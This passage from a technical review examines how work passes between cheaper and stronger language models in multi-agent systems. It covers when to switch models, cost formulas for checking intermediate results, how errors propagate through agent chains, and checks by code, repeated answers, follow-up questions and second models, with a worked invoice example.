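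| Weaker and stronger model | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Effect of the draft's content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-5-mini | 50.6% | 83.9% | 61.1% | 87.0% | −3.1 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini Flash | 28.5% | 78.1% | 43.1% | 86.0% | −7.9 points |

When stronger models reviewed a weaker model's drafts, they produced much better answers than the weaker model had, and better answers than they gave directly. But they did better still with an empty draft, so the content of the weak drafts made their answers worse and can't explain the gain over answering directly.

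It's odd that an empty draft raises accuracy by 26 to 43 points. Ning and colleagues suggest that the draft turns the task into completing and repairing a program. The direct prompt may also have made these models perform unusually badly, in which case x₃ understates what they can do alone.

Nearly all the harm came from wrong drafts. Among the problems that the stronger models solved with an empty draft, GPT-5-mini failed 16% and Gemini Flash failed 21% when the weaker model's draft was wrong, compared with 2% and 1% when it was right. Some of these failures are chance variation between runs, since the models also solved a few problems only with a wrong draft. With those subtracted, wrong drafts still lowered their scores by about 7 and 11 points.

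Correct drafts did almost nothing to offset this harm, because the stronger models could already solve nearly all of those problems. For GPT-5-mini, the harm also grew with difficulty, from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones.

On multiple-choice questions, the content of weak drafts had no significant effect in any of four comparisons. Gemini Flash scored 89.9% on graduate-level science questions without drafts and 87.4% with drafts from GPT-4o-mini, which was right only a third of the time. Ning and colleagues suggest that a reviewer can easily discard a short rationale but tends to keep the many specific choices in a program. That may be right, but the questions Gong and colleagues used also had short answers, and the models that received wrong answers did copy them. Ning and colleagues' review prompt explicitly asked for errors, which may have helped.

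When the roles were reversed, drafts from the stronger model raised the weaker reviewers' scores on the programming problems by 3.2 and 25.1 points. As in the coding handovers, a model benefited from inheriting work better than its own.

### When to switch

The earlier a stronger model takes over, the less faulty work it inherits. In experiments by Ganz and colleagues, quality recovery with the full history averaged 57% for Claude at the three earliest switch points and 39% at the four latest. For GPT, it fell from 44% to 30%. But switching early uses more of the expensive model, so the aim is to switch only once the cheap model's work starts to go wrong.

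*TACIT-SWITCH* (Lei and Huang, 2026) presents a program that decides when to hand a task from a cheap model to a stronger one. It monitors the cheap model for signs of trouble, such as invalid actions, uncertainty and lack of progress, and adds them into a running score. Once the score is high enough, the stronger model takes over permanently. The program's training labels came from another AI model, which read failed runs and marked the range of steps at which a stronger model could still have rescued the task.

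They tested the program on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model handing over to a 27-billion-parameter one. The program solved 159 of 274 tasks, while always switching after 16 actions solved 137 at about the same cost. The larger model alone solved 163 and cost 14% more.

Lei and Huang also tested the timing on 75 tasks that the larger model had solved alone and the smaller one had failed. The larger model solved 56 when the switch came three actions before the recommended step, 52 when it came at that step, and 47 when it came three actions after. In a separate set of 50 tasks, however, it solved 38, 37 and 37 when the switch came just before, at and just after the recommended step, so a few actions either way may not matter much.

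The larger model therefore failed at least a quarter of the 75 tasks after taking over, though it had solved all of them when it worked on them from the start. Inherited problems may be the reason, but so may chance. In repeated runs of 100 other tasks, the larger model got different results on 26.

Continuing held up better here than in coding. Lei and Huang tested both restarting and continuing with another switching program, which makes a single decision after four actions. With the decision rule tuned for each option, restarting solved 115 tasks and continuing solved 147, at similar cost. Restarting is more expensive than continuing, so a limited budget covers fewer restarts.

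Household chores also leave little for the receiver to repair. In one task, the smaller model had to put a clean ladle on a dining table. It picked up the ladle on its second action, then kept putting it down and picking it up again without washing it. The larger model took over after nine actions and finished in six more. It could see where the ladle was and that it was still dirty, whereas a receiver that takes over a half-finished program first has to find any wrong assumption in it.

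## Checking intermediate results when cheap models do the work

A system can keep the weaker model's work instead of restarting, and check it in a separate step before the stronger model builds on it. Whether this makes sense depends on what the check costs, how many errors it misses and how often it rejects correct values.

### When a check pays for itself

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, modelled a person who hands a task to an AI system and decides how hard to check the result. If the person finds an error, they redo the task themselves. Checking is then worthwhile if

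error rate × share of errors found × (value of redoing the task − cost of redoing it) > cost of checking

This leaves out false alarms. A real checker also flags some correct values, and redoing those costs money and occasionally spoils them. To include this, let e be the sender's error rate and f the stronger model's error rate when it redoes a value, as before. Let d be the share of wrong values that the check flags and a the share of correct values that it flags. Let k be the price of checking one item, R the price of redoing one, and L the loss from one wrong final result. The check pays if

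e·d·[(1 − f)L − R] > k + (1 − e)·a·(R + fL)

The left side is the loss prevented minus the cost of the repairs, and the right side is the cost of the check and its false alarms. The rule assumes that every wrong value the check misses ends up in the final result. If the receiver would have repaired some of them anyway, the check is worth less.

Suppose a cheap model adds up 1,000 invoices at a cost of 0.1 cents per invoice and gets 100 totals wrong. A strong model would get 10 wrong but cost 4 cents per invoice, the same forty-to-one ratio as between Opus and Haiku. Each wrong total costs $1 to fix later. In 80 of the cheap model's 100 errors, it copied the amounts correctly but added them wrongly. In the other 20, it misread an amount.

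A calculator check adds up the amounts the cheap model wrote down and costs 0.01 cents per invoice. It finds all 80 addition errors but none of the misreadings. It also flags 9 correct totals, perhaps because those invoices have a discount line that the check doesn't handle. The strong model redoes whatever the check flags.

| Arrangement | Cost of models and checks | Wrong invoices | Total cost with losses |
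|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model, no check | $1 | 100 | $101 |
| Strong model redoes a random 10% | $5 | 91 | $96 |
| Calculator check | $5 | 21 | $26 |
| Strong model redoes everything | $41 | 10 | $51 |
| Strong model only, no delegation | $40 | 10 | $50 |

Having the strong model redo every invoice costs a dollar more than never using the cheap model, and just as many invoices are wrong. In general, delegation saves nothing once the strong model redoes a share of the items equal to 1 − (cheap price ÷ strong price). That share is 97.5% here, but it would be only 50% if the cheap model cost half as much as the strong one. In Gu and Lin's coding tasks, delegation saved $1.41 per task, and having the strong model repeat each task would have cost $2.11.

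A random sample is a poor way to fix errors. Having the strong model redo an invoice costs 4 cents and prevents 9 cents of losses on average, so redoing all the invoices saves ten times as much as redoing a tenth of them. A sample is more useful for estimating e, the sender's error rate, which the rule above requires. If 10 of 100 sampled totals are wrong, e is probably between 5% and 18%.

The best choice also depends on the loss from each wrong invoice. If that loss is below about 5 cents, no check is worth its cost. If it is above about $3.25, using the strong model alone is cheaper than delegating with the calculator, because of the losses from the 20 misread invoices. If a person had to redo the flagged invoices at $2 each, the company would spend $178 to prevent about $80 of losses, so it would do better to leave the errors in.

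The strong model's 1% error rate is probably optimistic for the totals the cheap model got wrong, which tend to be harder. Huang and colleagues model how a person who puts in the effort of checking but bears only part of the loss can sensibly choose to check less than their employer would want. The same could happen in a company where one team pays for the model calls and another handles the complaints.

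### When to discard a suspect message

Sometimes a system has no corrected value to offer. It can only discard the sender's message and let the receiver work from the evidence. Suppose that discarding a wrong message raises the receiver's score by G points on average, and discarding a right one lowers it by H. If a share P of the flagged messages really are wrong (the checker's precision), discarding them pays when P·G > (1 − P)·H, which means

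P > H/(G + H)

Gong and colleagues put this break-even precision at about 66% on BIRD, the database benchmark, and 94% on 2WikiMultihopQA, and their results support both figures. With GPT-4o-mini as receiver, discarding the wrong drafts gained 10.9 points on BIRD and 1.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA. They report in an appendix that discarding every draft lost 1.3 points on BIRD over 150 items. Since 92 of those drafts were wrong, discarding the 58 right ones must have lost 20.7 points on average, and 20.7/(10.9 + 20.7) is 66%. The same calculation for 2WikiMultihopQA gives a loss of 25.4 points and a break-even of 94%. They state no break-even for LBMusique, but the calculation gives a loss of about 19 points and a break-even of 74%.

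They also tried a real detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read each draft with the evidence and judged whether the draft was wrong:

| Benchmark | Drafts that were wrong | Break-even precision | Detector's precision | Share of wrong drafts found | Score before and after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 61% | 66% | 92% | 61% | 40.0 → 46.0 |
| LBMusique | 44% | 74% | 81% | 43% | 53.9 → 55.3 |
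| 2WikiMultihopQA | 13% | 94% | 35% | 44% | 74.2 → 73.0 |

On all three benchmarks, the scores moved in the direction the rule predicts, but the changes are small for samples of 120 to 160 items.

The detector's false alarm rate was only slightly higher on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it flagged 13 of 104 correct drafts, than on BIRD, where it flagged 5 of 58. Its precision was much lower on 2WikiMultihopQA mainly because only 16 drafts there were wrong. The same detector can therefore help when the cheap model makes many errors but do harm when it makes few, so a company that upgrades its cheap model should measure the detector's precision again.

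Discarding flagged drafts helped on BIRD and LBMusique, even though the detector missed 39% of the wrong drafts on BIRD and 57% on LBMusique. On BIRD, discarding flagged drafts added 6.0 points, more than milder responses did. Two methods of verifying or repairing the receiver's answer added 0.7 points each, and having the receiver refine its own answer added 2.0.

### Where in the chain to check

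*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) tested where to place checks in a chain of four agents that turned company filings into a financial report. A researcher extracted figures, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer checked the prose for consistency. Only the researcher saw the filings. After the researcher's step, a program altered 346 figures, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

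In their model, an error passes through four states as it moves down the chain. It begins as a raw fact, becomes part of a derived calculation, then part of a narrative, and finally becomes invisible. In the invoice example, 3,875 might become "9% more than last month", then "billing grew strongly", and then a sentence in an approved report. A checker can compare 3,875 with the invoice but can't recover the figure from "billing grew strongly".

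Singh and Pawar compared three versions of the chain. Altered figures survived into the final report 60.7% of the time with no checks, 58.4% with one check at the end, and 16.2% with the same check after every handoff. The check was a program that compared numbers with reference figures, and it flagged a correct value only once in 266 interventions. Singh and Pawar conclude that the end check failed because the earlier steps had destroyed the evidence.

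However, the end check could not lower the survival rate, because no agent came after it to correct any errors it flagged. The 2.3-point difference is therefore probably chance variation between runs. A fairer test would have let the end check send the report back for correction.

Another experiment suggests that errors become harder to detect by the final report. GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of the altered figures in the researcher's output without seeing the filings, but only 50.9% in the final report. The number-matching program's rate fell from 91.9% to 67.1%. Some of this decline may be harmless, because agents drop figures as they summarise, and a wrong figure left out of the report can't be flagged.

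The model assigns the three handoffs escape probabilities (the share of errors that each check misses) of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Multiplying these gives a predicted error survival rate of 10.6%, compared with the measured 16.2%. Singh and Pawar therefore recommend prioritizing paying for the first check, then the second, and doubt that the third is worth its cost.

The later values understate how well the late checks worked, because each is a share of all 346 errors, including those no longer in the text. By the writer's step, only 24.6% of the altered figures were still there. The third check flagged 10.7% of the original errors, which is more than 40% of those that remained. Measured the same way, the second check caught about three quarters of the remaining errors, nearly as large a share as the first.

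The first check found 75.4% of the errors, and all three together found 76.9%, so the later two added little to detection. Yet 70.2% of the altered figures still appeared in the analyst's output after the first check. The check only attached a note with the correction, and the analyst seems often to have kept the wrong figure, or perhaps mentioned both. The second check may have mattered because it repeated the correction. Singh and Pawar didn't test the first check on its own, so their results don't show that it would be enough.

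A program that replaces the wrong value in the message, instead of adding a note, would avoid this problem. It might also help when the wrong figure disappears from the report but the right one doesn't replace it, which happened in 87 of the 266 interventions.

The check accepted any number within 2% of the reference. The total of 3,875 is 2.4% higher than the correct 3,785, so the check would only just have caught it. If the sender had instead swapped the last two digits and reported 3,758, the error would have passed. The check also can't catch a wrong claim that contains no number.

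### Choosing steps in a branching workflow

The earliest handoff is easy to find in a single chain, but many workflows branch or loop. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) developed REPA, a method that predicts how far an error will spread. They ran the same question with and without a planted error, and a language model scored how much each agent's input and output changed. REPA uses these scores to estimate how much of a change each agent passes on, then combines the estimates along the workflow's paths. If each of three agents in a row passed on 80% of a change, about half of it would reach the end.

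Across six workflows and three Qwen models, REPA's predictions of which conditions would spread errors most had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the final output directly from the planted error. REPA was only slightly better than the regression at predicting the size of the changes, so it's more useful for ranking conditions than for estimating losses.

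REPA chooses which agent to repair by measuring the decline in each agent's work and subtracting the part that earlier agents explain. The agent with the largest remainder is the likely source. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, this method found it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose work had changed most. Accuracy was about 17% with agents disabled. Restoring the instructions of the agent REPA chose raised it to about 31%, close to the intact system's 32%.

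REPA can also choose which agent should receive extra evidence. Giving retrieved documents only to that agent used 55% to 60% of the tokens needed to give them to every agent. Accuracy was 2 points lower with one model, 4 points higher with another, and considerably more than 2 points lower with the third.

The same experiments suggest a simpler rule, which is to start by checking whatever many agents read. A factual error in the shared input lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 points, while an error given to just one agent lowered it by 2 to 4. The largest model, with 122 billion parameters, was the most accurate without planted errors but still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input. Singh and Pawar similarly recommend a check before any agent writes to a shared memory, though they didn't test this.

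REPA needs around 100 paired runs to measure an agent, and presumably new runs if the model changes. It measures how much the content changes, not whether the final answer is wrong.

Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate the risk of an error after a run has finished. Their method, IE-Prop, reads each exchange between a sender and a receiver and learns two effects on the receiver's risk, δ₀ if the sender was right and δ₁ if it was wrong. Since nobody knows which is true, IE-Prop weights the two by r, the sender's own estimated risk:

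adjustment = (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁

If the text suggests that the receiver corrected a wrong message, δ₁ can be negative, which lowers the estimated risk. The method works down the chain, using each agent's risk to estimate the next one's.

Ganguly and colleagues measured how often a wrong final answer gets a higher risk score than a right one, where 0.5 is chance. IE-Prop's rate was about 0.05 higher on average than that of a method that read only the receiver's text. But for four-agent chains answering mathematics and medical questions, its rate ranged from 0.52 to 0.74. That's probably too unreliable for discarding messages automatically, though it could help to decide which finished runs to repeat first. All the agents were small Qwen3 models with at most 4 billion parameters. Because IE-Prop needs the receiver's output, it can't stop the receiver from using an error.

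### Checking with code

A calculator needs little compute and doesn't make the mistakes typical of a language model. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that checks equations while a model is still writing. It extracts each equation and uses a computer algebra system to compare the two sides, which takes 22 to 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. If the sides differ, the program deletes everything the model wrote after the equation, adds a sentence giving the two conflicting values and lets the model continue.

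Checking intermediate results with a program raised the accuracy of three open models by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, and used 6% to 7% more tokens. The most accurate of the three, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, gained the most, going from 62.4% to 68.0%. It improved mainly on problems it solved only some of the time. The program adds no knowledge, so it can't do much for a model that doesn't know how to solve the problem.

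The program flagged 22% to 72% of the answers that were wrong without it, depending on the model. Of those flagged answers, 21% to 51% were right when the program intervened. Overall, the number of wrong answers fell by only 1.8% to 14.9%, partly because repeated attempts vary by chance and some right answers may have become wrong.

False alarms were common but did little harm. The program intervened in 53% of the 30-billion-parameter model's answers. Even if it flagged 72% of that model's wrong answers, about half of the answers it flagged would have been right anyway. Some of these contained slips that the model later fixed, and others contained equations that hold only under the problem's own assumptions. A checker with this many false alarms can still be useful when a flag only triggers a request to redo one step, but it would need much higher precision if the system discarded every flagged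 answer.

A program like this would reject "1,240 + 385 + 2,160 = 3,875". If the cheap model misread 385 as 335 and wrote "1,240 + 335 + 2,160 = 3,735", the equation would pass because the sum is correct. Elimelech and colleagues note that their program also misses unsuitable methods and sound calculations that start from a false premise.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Another option is to ask the cheap model several times and accept an answer only if enough attempts agree. If each attempt costs a fortieth as much as one by the strong model, eight attempts cost a fifth as much as a single strong attempt. Random slips such as swapped digits are unlikely to recur in the same place, so requiring agreement should remove many of them.

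Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, worked out how good any such check must be before later steps can safely build on the result. In their procedure, a model attempts a step until an attempt passes the check, and the first to pass becomes the input to the next step. Let α be the share of accepted results that are wrong. If a task has N steps and the acceptable chance of failure is δ, then reliability is guaranteed only if

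α < 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N)

To keep the chance of failure below 5%, α must be below 5% for one step, 1.7% for three, 0.5% for ten and 0.05% for a hundred. These limits hold even in the worst case, where no later step repairs an error. If the system repairs some of its errors, the check can be less accurate.

Retries do not reduce α, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the invoice example, the calculator accepts 911 totals, of which 20 are wrong, so α is 2.2%. If the cheap model retried the flagged invoices with the same chance of each kind of error, 2.2% of the newly accepted totals would also be wrong. Retries leave fewer invoices without an answer, but only a better check or a better model reduces α. By the formula, an α of 2.2% would be low enough for a task with two such steps but not three.

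Agreement between attempts doesn't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If a smudge makes 385 look like 335, all eight attempts may agree on 3,735. Liu and colleagues compared selection by agreement with selection by answer key on pairs of mathematics problems, and the model's success on the second problem differed by at most 1.6 points. But the second problem did not depend on the first, so a wrong first answer may have done no harm. They acknowledge that the result doesn't show how often wrong answers pass the agreement check.

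### A question back to the sender

Lin and colleagues built AgentAsk, a small model that processes each message between agents and determines whether to send a question about it, which agent to send it to and what the question should be. They trained it on examples generated by a stronger model, then with reinforcement learning that penalised unnecessary questions.

Adding AgentAsk to four multi-agent systems raised their average scores by 3.3 to 3.5 points across five benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Using GPT-5 to ask the questions instead raised them by 4.4 to 4.7 points. On school mathematics with one of the systems, AgentAsk increased running time by 8% and cost by 5%, whereas GPT-5 increased running time by 29% and cost by 34%.

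AgentAsk stopped after one question in 82.5% of cases of missing information and 75.4% of cases of signal corruption, the category that includes wrong totals. Stopping doesn't prove that the value was then correct, because a sender that confidently repeated 3,875 might also end the questioning.

It is therefore more useful for the receiver to ask "Which amounts did you add?" than "Is 3,875 correct?", since the cheap model may just repeat its answer to the second question. A list of amounts gives the receiver something it can check, which moves it from case A to case B. Asking can't help if the cheap model misread the invoice and reports the misread amount again.

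### A second model

A second language model can check things that code can't, such as whether a summary leaves out an important condition. Stronger models can catch more errors even without the source. When Singh and Pawar asked models to flag suspicious figures in the researcher's output, Llama-3-70B caught 51.4% of the altered ones and Qwen3.5-397B caught 87.0%. Both caught altered percentages more often than altered dollar amounts, because a change of 15% or more in a large company's costs can still look plausible. Singh and Pawar don't report how many correct figures the models flagged, so the detection rates don't show which model is the better checker.

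If the checker has the source, it can work out its own answer and compare. An error then gets through when the checker makes the same mistake as the sender. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models that are both wrong give the same answer. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Among 349 models on another set, the figure was 42%, against 13% at random.

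Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues' regression suggests that this effect is more limited when the sender is weak, although the findings have led to concern that a stronger checker adds little.

Suppose the sender makes 100 errors, an average checker gets 40 of those items wrong too, and a stronger checker gets 20 wrong. If wrong answers coincided only at random, about 13 errors would get past the average checker and 7 past the stronger one. The regression gives these figures instead, where "weak" and "strong" mean one standard deviation below or above average accuracy:

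| Sender | Checker | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Errors that get through, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Average | 55% | 22 |
| Weak | Strong | 58% | 12 |
| Strong | Average | 66% | 26 |
| Strong | Strong | 74% | 15 |

Shared mistakes roughly double the number of errors that get through, but the stronger checker still catches nearly half of those that the average one misses. Shared mistakes are a bigger problem when the sender is also strong, so the problem may grow as cheap models improve. The shares of 40 and 20 are only illustrative, and a better sender's errors would probably be on harder items, which the checker would also get wrong more often. Two models are also more likely to give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question than to an open calculation. When reading an invoice, they are unlikely to swap the same digits but could easily misread the same smudged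 text.

Shared mistakes can also distort the cost calculation. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overestimates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks their wrong answers as right when it makes the same mistakes. A company that uses its strong model to grade a sample of the cheap model's work may therefore underestimate the error rate, e, and conclude that the work needs less checking than it does.

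Switching to a different model can still work better than having the same one try again. On the 92 BIRD items with wrong drafts, Gong and colleagues discarded the draft and had a model answer from scratch. GPT-4o-mini, which had written the drafts, gained 10.9 points. GPT-4.1-mini, which is about equally accurate on BIRD, gained 17.4, and the most likely reason is that it was less prone to repeat GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. Across eight replacement models, accuracy alone explained 77% of the variation in the gains.

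A checker that sees the sender's answer may adopt it, as receivers often do. It's safer to hide the answer, have the checker produce its own and let a program compare the two. This takes as much work as redoing the task, so it makes sense mainly for values that an error-propagation model or a quick check has already flagged.

### What the handoff must carry

Each of these checks needs something to compare the value with. In Singh and Pawar's chain, agents passed on only text, with no record of where a figure came from. A handoff that a later step can check has to include the value, the method that produced it and the source data, or at least a link to the data. For the invoice, each addition makes a further check possible:

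| What the sender passes on | What a check can find | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| "Total: 3,875" | A total far outside the usual range | Any plausible wrong total |
| The total and the sum, 1,240 + 385 + 2,160 | The addition error, with a calculator | A misread or missing amount |
| The total, the sum and a link to the invoice | A misread amount, by reading the invoice again | A mistake in the invoice itself, or a misreading that the checker shares |

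The value and the sum should be in labelled fields, so a program can find them without interpreting a paragraph. Singh and Pawar suggest that structured handoffs like this might keep errors from going unnoticed in prose, but they didn't test any. Passing on the link costs almost nothing, and reading the invoice adds a cost only when a check requires it.

The fields also need to show which parts a check has covered. Liu and colleagues point out that checking an answer doesn't verify the accompanying reasoning. If a calculator has corrected the total to 3,785 but the sender's explanation still contains 3,875, a receiver that reads both may use the wrong one. The system should therefore correct the figure everywhere it appears, or keep the explanation for the checker and give the receiver only the corrected total and the link.
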